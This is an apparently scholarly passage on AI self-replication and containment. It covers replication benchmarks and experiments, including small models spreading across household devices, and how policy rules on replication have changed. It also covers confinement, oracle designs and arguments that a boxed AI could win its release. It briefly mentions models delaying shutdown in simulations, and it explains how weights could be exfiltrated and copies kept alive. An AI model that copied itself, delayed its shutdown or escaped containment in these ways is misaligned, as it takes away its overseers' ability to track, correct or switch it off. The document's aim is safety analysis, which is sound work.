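The same argument applies to a whole galaxy. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, uses local material to build copies of itself and sends them on. After 37 doublings, a single probe would have produced enough copies for each of 100 billion stars. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) puts the time needed to colonise the Milky Way at between one million and 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and most habitable planets are older, so it is puzzling that we see no sign of other civilisations. One proposed explanation, the "deadly probes" hypothesis, is that some civilisation launched probes that destroy others, either by design or because a copying error changed their purpose. As with grey goo, a single launch would be enough, so a ban would have to hold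 on every inhabited world for billions of years. The hypothesis also has to explain why the probes have left the Earth alone. They may be waiting for radio signals, or they may not exist. Ćirković also mentions the possibility that civilisations able to build such probes decide they are too dangerous to their makers and never launch any.

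## Preventing AI systems from copying themselves

Von Neumann's machine had to build copies of itself out of parts, but a computer program only has to duplicate some files and start them on another computer. The waste heat and sulphur shortages that would slow down Freitas's robots are therefore no obstacle to a program. The limit on a self-copying AI system is the supply of computers it can use and keep.

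An AI system that can copy itself is worth restricting even if it can't kill anyone. People can switch off a system that runs in one place, but its creators can't easily track down or shut off copies running in places they don't know about, as safety experts argue in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Copying therefore weakens every other restriction, including any that people might want to add later.

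### What has to be copied, and what a copy needs

An AI system replicates itself if, without human help, it makes a working copy that can make further copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires a complete and functional replica on another machine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to maintain its copies. It divides the ability to self-replicate into exfiltration, which means getting the model's files out to another server, and adaptation to the conditions there.

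A complete copy of an AI agent has three parts. The weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them, and they hold everything the model has learned. The code loads the weights, which do nothing on their own, and calculates the model's answers. The running environment includes the instructions, tools, stored notes and permissions that turn the model into an agent. Without this environment, the weights and code work only as a chatbot that responds to questions.

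To last, the copy also needs computing power, usually money, and continued access to the machine it runs on. Different people control each of these:

| What a copy needs | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, unless it has already published them |
| Code | Almost nobody, because good versions are free |
| Running environment | The operator who grants the tools and permissions |
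| Computing power | Cloud companies and the owners of devices |
| Money | Banks, payment services and anyone who might hire the system |
| Access | Whoever administers the machine |

A model's size also affects how easily a copy can be hidden. Nolan reports that some leading models probably have more than 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, that is 5 terabytes, and a model this large is too big to hide because it has to run in a data centre, where its developer can monitor it. A model with one billion weights can fit into a file of 768 megabytes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes putting one on a cheap home computer and giving it three rules and a list of three devices to control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. For now, the models that are easiest to hide are too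 weak to do much, but that protection will shrink as small models improve.

### Ability and inclination

Uuk and colleagues distinguish between capability, which is whether a system can copy itself, and propensity, which is whether it would. If researchers tell a system to copy itself and it succeeds, they have learned about its capability but almost nothing about its propensity.

Whether capability or propensity matters more depends on who has the model. A thief, or anyone who downloads a published model, can order it to replicate, so its inclinations offer little protection. Anthropic (2023) took this view in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The company classified models by their underlying abilities even if safety training made them refuse to use those abilities, because someone could almost certainly undo that training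 for less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train. Propensity matters more for a model that stays on its developer's computers and receives instructions only from its developer.

There is much less evidence about whether AI systems tend to copy themselves than about whether they can. The workplace simulations by Zhang and colleagues are only indirect evidence, because delaying a shutdown is very different from setting up a copy elsewhere.

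### When copies persist

A population of copies lasts only if new ones appear faster than old ones disappear. Let b be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes per day, and d the share of copies that disappear per day, whether because somebody removes them, a payment fails or an owner unplugs the device. After t days, the expected number is:

N(t) = N(0) × (1 + b − d)ᵗ

In an example with invented rates, there are 1,000 copies and each makes a new one every ten days on average, so b is 0.10. If 8 per cent of copies disappear each day, the population grows by 2 per cent a day and doubles in 35 days. If defenders raise the daily loss to 12 per cent, the population shrinks by 2 per cent a day, halves in about 34 days, and takes about eleven months to fall below a single copy. A modest change in the removal rate therefore decides whether the population grows or shrinks.

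A small number of copies can die out by chance. If copies arise and disappear independently at the first pair of rates, the chance that the descendants of a single copy eventually die out is d/b, or 80 per cent. With 20 copies at the start, the chance that every line dies out is about 1 per cent. Catching a replicator early therefore helps far more than catching it late.

The formula assumes that b and d stay constant, but both would change. Suitable computers would run out, and defenders who found a weakness common to all the copies might remove most of them at once. Still, the condition shows that a test that stops after a model makes one copy is incomplete, because it gives some information about b but none about d.

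### Tests of replication

The best-known early result came in December 2024 from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software tools and an instruction to replicate. Meta's model produced a live, separate copy in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent, and the team announced that AI had already crossed a red line. But the models already had access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. The experiment also did not show that a copy could survive anywhere else.

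In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computing power, and persisting there for a long time. Their test suite, RepliBench, covers these with 86 tasks in 20 families. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. The best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. A model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would meet that standard, so it is a weak test of reliability, but it is a more reasonable test of danger if a system can keep trying.

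Success on individual steps is also weak evidence that a model can complete the whole chain. A model that completes each of ten steps 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten only 35 per cent of the time, if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. But a model that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which the system is under persistent threat of termination. Their report covers 13 models, with disclosed sizes ranging from 27 billion to a trillion weights. The threat gives a system a reason to copy itself, so the scenario bears on propensity as well as capability, though it doesn't show how often such a reason would arise in ordinary use. In a separate part of the report, on agents that expand their own memory and tools, they found that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection against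 changes in behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on telling a system not to replicate.

*AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* (Live in the Future, 2026) describes end-to-end tests that Palisade Research published in May 2026. The models were told to replicate, and they faced deliberately weak targets with no monitoring. Models copied their own weights to another machine in up to 33 per cent of attempts, and a closed model installed a different model's weights in 81 per cent.

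In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies of how people might lose control of AI. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because one of the two available studies offered weak evidence that models had the ability and the other offered weak evidence that they did not.

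The Fudan and RepliBench results also seem to conflict, but they answer different questions. A model that is good at starting a copy on its own machine can still be bad at keeping one running on computers that other people control. "Speculative" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Uuk and colleagues collected studies only up to August 2025, so their review excludes the 2026 tests. The most realistic test of whether an AI system could survive in the world would be to release one and try to remove it, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that strong evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly.

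### Small models on household devices

Most of this work assumed that a replicating system would need powerful computers. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published experiments suggesting that it might not. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small models may be able to replicate across cheap household electronics, such as smart ovens and television boxes, within months.

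They examined three things:

- **Setting up on unfamiliar hardware.** A model with 9 billion weights got a working AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested.
- **Running on cheap devices.** They divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It worked, at 0.39 tokens per second, a token being a word or part of one.
- **The full cycle.** They set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, sealed them off behind a firewall, and told an AI program on one of them to copy itself to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only openly available model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

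A system running on television boxes would reason very slowly. At 0.39 tokens per second, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes, and a job that needed a million tokens of reasoning would take a month. Running many copies could partly make up for this. Nolan adds that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

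Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers call this date a rough estimate. The forecast is about ability under simplified conditions and doesn't predict that a replicator will be loose by then.

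The number of copies is predicted to double every few days, which is slow for software. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove an extra fifth of all the copies each day to stop the growth. That would be hard if the copies were in millions of homes and the residents didn't know about them.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiments had shown no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. The researchers' software launched the programs, the programs had orders to spread, and the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman concede that the machines required no login and treat their result as an upper bound on success in the real world. Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

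Kurtzer's complaint about orders applies only to propensity, which the experiment was not designed to measure. The more damaging limitation, recorded in The Dispute Index, is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. By a strict definition this was not self-replication, since a copy has to be able to do what its parent did. The warning therefore depends on small models becoming as capable as GLM-5.2, which Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from a trend. It is still reasonable to prepare for this, because small models have been improving quickly and the remaining gap is in skill rather than hardware.

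### How the rules have changed

The earliest widely endorsed rule on AI replication is one of the Asilomar principles, which researchers and industry leaders signed in 2017. It requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It permits such systems under those controls, although people sometimes cite it as a prohibition. Nobody designed today's language models to replicate, so a model that picked up the ability in general training would fall outside the principle as written, which covers only systems "designed" to do so.

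A statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 goes much further. The signatories agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it would apply to a closed model that installed a different model on another machine. Because the limit is on what a system is able to do, a system could cross it in a laboratory without ever having copied itself uninvited. On that reading, the Fudan team had some grounds for saying the line had been crossed, although the researchers' instruction to replicate was arguably a form of approval.

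Neither document binds anyone. A company's own policy can come closer to a working rule, because it can specify how to test whether a model has crossed the line and what happens if it has. In September 2023 Anthropic made "autonomous replication in the lab" one of two triggers for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3. A model would meet this trigger by succeeding at 50 per cent of a set of tasks with no human trying to stop it. Anthropic promised to pause training if the matching safeguards weren't ready. These included security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and states could do so only at significant expense.

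Anthropic deliberately set the trigger low. It expected that a model at this level would probably not survive in the real world or get past even simple security. Its early guess was that replication in the real world would define the next level. A model at that level could gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

The trigger lasted about a year, until version 2.0 of the policy replaced it with a checkpoint in October 2024. Live in the Future explains that reaching the checkpoint did not automatically bring in stricter safeguards. The checkpoint also measured general autonomous work, such as software tasks that take a person several hours, rather than copying specifically. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds: help with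 known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None mentions replication. Live in the Future reports that OpenAI likewise moved replication from its safety categories to a list of research topics, so finding that a model can replicate would not prevent its release.

Live in the Future blames commercial incentives, since the rules loosened while AI systems' ability to copy themselves grew. That order of events is right, but it doesn't establish the motive. A respectable argument for the change is that copying is dangerous mainly because of what a system would do with its copies. Under Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, developers should show that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and escaping to another computer could be part of such sabotage.

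But that threshold mainly concerns systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, which excludes a small model on a television box. Outsiders could also check the old trigger more easily, because it was a 50 per cent success rate on listed tasks and required less judgment than assessing a "strong argument" for safety. The company dropped the trigger just as models approached it, so reaching that level would no longer force it to stop and decide what to do.

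### What a ban could achieve

Software copies itself all the time. Cloud services start extra copies of a program when more customers arrive, backup systems duplicate data every night, and an AI agent may launch ten more instances of its model to share a job. If each copy needed a person's explicit approval, as a literal reading of the Beijing statement implies, ordinary computing would become impractical. A ban therefore has to be narrower. The best version would probably forbid any copy that the operator cannot list and switch off. It would allow the agent's ten extra instances if they ran under the operator's account and stopped when told to, but it would forbid even one copy on a stranger's machine.

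This rule would work for companies that keep their model weights private. They can restrict who and what has access to the weights, log every instance that starts, and require a person to approve large file transfers. It would do little about models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these, no company controls where they run, and the developer cannot recall them. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its use in late 2025.

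Developers can restrict an open model only before they release it. Anthropic recognised in 2023 that a model with dangerous abilities might never pass its safety tests if the weights were to be public, because users could remove the safeguards. It would be sensible to require a replication test before every open release. The test would have to allow for later improvements, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is published, and one that narrowly passes may be dangerous a few months later.

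Securing devices may be more effective than restricting models. A ban reduces how often a replicator gets loose, whereas better security slows the growth of every replicator, including those released by people who ignore the ban. In the example above, where b is 0.10 and d is 0.12, each escaped copy leads to an average of only six copies, including itself, before its line dies out. If security kept b below d everywhere, a few escapes would be only a nuisance. Kurtzer's criticism that the result depended on machines without a login supports this approach, since it suggests that requiring logins would help. AI can also help improve security. Live in the Future mentions that an automated system at Mozilla found 271 unknown weaknesses in Firefox in a single run.

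Securing devices everywhere is difficult. Mozilla can send a fix to its users within days, but the maker of a $55 television box may never issue one, and its owner would not know to ask. If AI systems can copy themselves across one neglected type of device, they can persist there however secure everything else becomes. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to spread through but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". People have tolerated ordinary computer worms for decades, but a replicator capable of causing extinction would be much less tolerable. This is a good reason to keep the weights of the most capable models from leaking.

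Better security also doesn't stop people from willingly hosting a copy of an AI system. Someone who believes that an AI deserves to survive, or who wants to use it as a weapon, can give it a computer and pay the electricity bill. The copy then has computing power, money and access, all legally obtained, and a court or the police would have to remove it.

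## Cutting an AI system off from the outside world

Nobody can host a copy of an AI system unless its files leave the computers where it was built. Containment, or boxing, limits an agent's reach to try to prevent this and any other harm outside. It keeps the agent inside an environment from which it has no unapproved effect. Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before there was powerful AI to contain, because they wanted to run programs they did not trust.

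### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, customers often shared a large computer, and a customer might use a program that belonged to somebody else. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how the customer could stop such a program from secretly passing data to the program's owner. A program that calculates taxes has to read the customer's income, so the customer can't protect that data by denying access and must instead stop the program from sending it anywhere else.

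Lampson wanted a method that would work on an arbitrary program. The customer would not have to understand the program or predict what it would do. Some programs might stop working under confinement, which Lampson accepted, but none of them would be able to leak. Data could get out through three kinds of channel:

- **Storage**, such as a file that the confined program can write and an outside program can read.
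- **Legitimate channels**, such as the bill. The owner has to see the bill, so a program that sets the amount can hide data in it.
- **Covert channels**, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the shared computer.

The simplest rule is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson found this "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output need help from the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program could call only programs that were trusted or also confined, and that the customer should determine everything that went into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down to hide its effect on the machine. Since this might be inefficient, Lampson also offered a less strict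 option of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate.

In a 1975 response quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), Lipner thought that the first two kinds of channel could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson also doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

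### Physical and informational channels

A physical channel, such as a robot arm or a laboratory machine, moves matter or energy. An informational channel carries a message, whose effect depends on who or what receives it. Developers can remove all of a system's physical channels, because a computer with no motors attached cannot push anything. But they have to keep at least one informational channel for anyone to learn anything from the system.

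*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises Bostrom's list of ways to limit what a superintelligence can do. One is boxing, which covers both kinds of channel. The others are rewards that people control, inferior hardware or data, and triggers that shut the system off when it becomes too dangerous. None of these changes the system's goals, so they are meant to work even if the goals are bad.

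Full isolation is easier now than in 1973 in one respect. Covert channels come mostly from sharing hardware, and a developer can now give an AI system its own computer, with no network connection, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. This is expensive but not impossible for a leading model, which needs a good part of a data centre.

A bigger difference between the two problems is that Lampson's assumes the customer can safely read the results. His definition bars a confined program from sending information to anyone "except its caller", the customer who has paid for the results. If the program is a powerful AI system, the person who reads its results is the most important channel to the outside world, and even a perfect solution to Lampson's problem would leave that channel open.

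### Oracles and narrow answers

The usual proposal is an oracle, a system that is allowed only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Unlike Bengio's Scientist AI, which is supposed to have no goals, an oracle may well have some, and the restriction limits what it can do about them. *Dreams of Friendliness* warns against forgetting that an oracle may have goals. A system that finds good answers is still under some pressure to select one output over another, even though answering questions feels to people like a passive activity that needn't involve wanting anything.

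Developers can restrict an oracle further by limiting it to a list of permitted answers. An answer chosen from a list of k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information.

| Permitted answer | Number of options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or silence | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One name from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space | 27¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 4,755 bits |

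Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system limited in this way a low-bandwidth oracle. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its greatest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. An oracle that can say anything will choose that output. They therefore suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate well, though it seems safe to suppose that a bare "yes" is below the limit.

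An oracle can answer some useful questions with very little output. In one example, it has to name the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are k companies and its choice finishes in position r, the reward is (k − r)/(k − 1), which runs from 1 for the best company to 0 for the worst. With 101 companies, a choice that finished eleventh would earn 0.9.

There is no obvious way to score the answers to some questions. If the oracle picks a research project to fund, the project may do well, but nobody can tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. People could judge the difference subjectively, so even a very narrow answer can draw on a lot of knowledge about what people want.

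The bit count must include everything the reader can observe. If the oracle can choose in which second of a minute its answer appears, the timing can carry up to 5.9 bits, often more than the answer itself. Lampson's remedy works here if the operators release every answer at a fixed time they choose.

The bits also add up over time. A thousand answers of 10 bits each come to 10,000 bits, as much as 2,100 characters of free text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it also maximized later rewards, it might give a series of individually harmless answers that were dangerous together. Using several oracles doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose 5 bits is the most considered safe, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but unless people can check and reward the first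 half before running the second oracle, both could gain reward by completing a dangerous message.

The number of bits in an answer measures how many alternatives the system can choose between, not how much depends on the choice. "Is this vaccine safe?" takes one bit to answer, and a false "yes" could kill millions of people. Restricting a system to short answers is a good defence against persuasion, which requires longer messages, but it does almost nothing to prevent harm from a wrong answer that people are ready to act on.

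### The counterfactual oracle

Like any trusted forecaster, a low-bandwidth oracle can make its own forecasts come true, for example if investors rush to buy the shares it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice is to ask only questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the motive to influence readers. It works like this:

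1. A user asks for some number F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
2. A random process erases the answer with some small probability, in which case nobody ever reads it.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off. Only then does the user read the answer.

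In symbols, the reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true expected value. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². The expected score after an erasure is then:

E[S | erased] = −Var(F | erased) − (E[F | erased] − o)²

The oracle cannot change the first term, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on F. The second term reaches its best value, zero, when o equals E[F | erased]. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world does not affect the reward.

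Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company would make between 0 and 25 if the public saw no forecast. If the public did see one, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the network forecast 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. In the other episodes the error never disappeared, because the network was still predicting the profit each company would have made if the public had not seen the forecast.

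An ordinary oracle, by contrast, is rewarded when its public forecast comes true. For the same company, the only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This oracle would learn to announce 10.5, and its announcement would raise the profit from 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids steering the world in this way, but its forecasts are less accurate about the world its users live in.

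This limitation does not matter for some questions. A health ministry that asks how many people an epidemic will kill wants to know how many will die if it does not intervene, so that it can act to prevent those deaths. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes good warnings as self-negating prophecies for this reason. It also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer.

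### Where the counterfactual oracle breaks down

The experiment shows that the scoring produces the intended forecasts in a simple case. It does not test safety, because a network with 128 hidden neurons and a list of company profits could not have manipulated anyone.

The automatic scoring system still receives the answer after an erasure, so the argument holds only if the oracle cannot influence the scorer. The questions must also be ones that a machine can settle. If a hospital asks whether a treatment works, somebody has to carry out the treatment in the erased episodes too, without having seen the answer, or there is nothing to score. Training is also slow, because with a 1 per cent chance of erasure it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores.

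Users would have to be unusually disciplined. If the process erases an answer and the user puts the question to a second oracle, the first oracle may predict this, and its best forecast would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. This rule is easy to accept when the question is about company profits, but a government whose epidemic forecast had just been erased would be very tempted to break it.

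More seriously, the design controls only the reward, and a system may not end up caring about its reward. Bengio thinks a system could pick up a hidden goal in training. Such a system would have a motive to influence readers however its answers were scored, and it might accept a poor score in the few erased episodes to do so. The proof covers only an agent that maximises this reward over a single episode, and it is difficult to establish whether a trained system is such an agent.

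Even an honest answer can be dangerous. A correct forecast of which pathogen would spread fastest is useful to both a health ministry and an attacker, and the oracle's reward gives it no incentive to favor either. Much of what people want from advanced AI, such as a working program or a drug design, is also not a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer.

### The dilemma of the useful prisoner

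These designs are responses to an old argument that containment defeats its own purpose. It can be put in five steps:

1. A contained system can affect the outside world only through its channels.
2. If it has no channel out, nobody can learn anything from it, so it is useless.
3. If people do use a channel, what comes out changes what they do.
4. A sufficiently capable system can choose its output so that those changes include its own release or some other disaster.
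5. A sufficiently capable system therefore cannot be both useful and safely contained.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early argument against relying on confinement. He asks readers to imagine being confined to their houses, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. While the prisoner thinks for a year, the masters get through about half a minute's worth of thought. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He disagreed with Drexler, who thought that physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine a superhuman system's results and use them safely.

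Speed alone is less of an advantage than Vinge's story suggests. If the masters send one message an hour, the prisoner waits 114 years for each. That leaves plenty of time to plan a reply, but the prisoner can learn about the masters only at the masters' pace. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight. The story is convincing if the prisoner already understands people well.

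In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a "leakproof" arrangement in which researchers confine early AI systems, perhaps inside a simulated world. He argues that a fully leakproof arrangement would be impossible or at least pointless, because the system must affect us to be of any use, and even watching it lets information out. He thinks researchers would also have to stop information from getting in, since a system that had read human texts could work out how to influence its observers. Today's language models fail this condition before anyone confines them, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

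The first three steps are hard to dispute. The argument rests mainly on the fourth, which depends on what counts as "sufficiently capable". Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, playing the supervisor, to release it. The oracle succeeded surprisingly often. This is weak evidence about machines, but it counts against the assumption that a supervisor can simply refuse.

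The fourth step also assumes that the system can output enough information to do harm and has a reason to do so. A low-bandwidth oracle is meant to remove the first condition, and a counterfactual oracle the second. Neither is certain to work, but either could make a system safe even when it is capable enough that free conversation with it would be dangerous.

An isolated system can still be partly useful, though the second and third steps can make usefulness seem all or nothing. For example, it could search for mathematical proofs and pass each one to a simple program that checks it, reports only "valid" or "not valid", and then deletes it. Mathematicians would learn from a single bit that a theorem is true, without reading anything the system wrote. They would lose the explanation, which is often what they most want, but the result would still have value. This works because checking a proof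 is much easier than finding one. It would not work for a plan to end poverty, which no simple program can check.

### What limited use is worth

The most practical reason to contain a system may be to test whether it is safe to release. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), discuss how to build a container in which developers can safely test systems whose abilities and motives they do not yet know. Testing a system requires far less output from it than using it for work. Observers may only need to learn whether it tampered with its surroundings, and nobody has to follow its advice. However, a system that behaves well under observation may behave differently after its release.

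In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2020) reports general agreement that limits on capability are at best a temporary measure for superintelligence, and holds that where existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". The first claim is reasonable, but the second is too strong. Suppose each question put to a contained system carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. The total risk is about 1 per cent after 100 questions and 63 per cent after 10,000, so asking fewer questions is much safer, though not perfectly safe. A 1 per cent risk of extinction would still be far too high for most purposes. It might be acceptable only if the answers were likely to reduce a larger danger, such as releasing the system without understanding it.

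Chalmers likewise thinks that containment would probably fail against a system far beyond human intelligence but is worth using in the early stages, when people could observe systems without giving them control over anything. Yampolskiy would never release a superintelligent system, even one that seemed benign. Chalmers doubts that this is the right policy, because somebody will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later and it would be better if the first one were benign.

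Competition makes that likely. Vinge expected people to prefer unrestricted systems to safer but clearly inferior ones, and Branwen later argued similarly that agents would outcompete tools. An oracle limited to ten bits a day would be at an even greater disadvantage.

### The computability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that the limits of computing make containment impossible in principle. Their proof starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

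Suppose a procedure, Halt, could always tell whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If it does stop, Contrary runs forever. If it doesn't, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore stops if it runs forever, and runs forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

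Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms humans.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise harms nobody.
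4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. A report of harm means that T stops on I, and a report of no harm means that it does not.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

They define a superintelligent machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any other program and that its input, the state of the world, may be arbitrarily complex. A strategy that met their definition would have to solve the harming problem, so they conclude that no such strategy can be computed.

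They also use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. If superintelligence is such a property, no general procedure can recognise it either, and people might not know when superintelligent machines had arrived.

The proof that Harm cannot exist is correct. The abstract of the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), said that "total containment" was impossible, where the 2016 version had said "such containment". The word "total" is important because the theorem rules out only a perfect and fully general judge of harm.

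### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that nobody needs a procedure that works for every possible program. Programmers routinely predict what a particular piece of code will do, and developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, agrees that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. The board has only 19,683 possible patterns, including illegal ones, so a computer can check the program's move in each.

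A comparison made by Alfonseca and colleagues shows how a problem can be unsolvable in general but solvable in a particular case. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states produced 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case by proving that no such program runs longer before stopping, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

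Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence worth having could not fit within such limits, because it would work on epidemics, poverty and climate change and take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious argument about what people will find useful, but the theorem does not establish it. People could also restrict what an AI system produces instead of restricting the system itself. For example, a system too complex to verify might write a train timetable that a simple program can check line by line.

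Halting is rarely the difficulty with a language model. The model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and its operators can cap the number of tokens to ensure that it stops. Nobody can reliably predict how people will respond to the text, but that difficulty doesn't depend on Turing's proof about halting.

A guard can also block any program it cannot prove safe. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, says that the result makes a containment algorithm unusable, because a checker might run forever without reaching a verdict. A guard with a deadline avoids this problem. It could search for a proof of safety for an hour, for example, and block the program if it found none. It would always finish, and if its proofs were sound it would never let a harmful program through. It would also block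 some harmless programs, so it does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which requires allowing every harmless program. For powerful AI, such a guard may let through very little useful work at present, because nobody has a precise definition of harm from which to construct the proofs.

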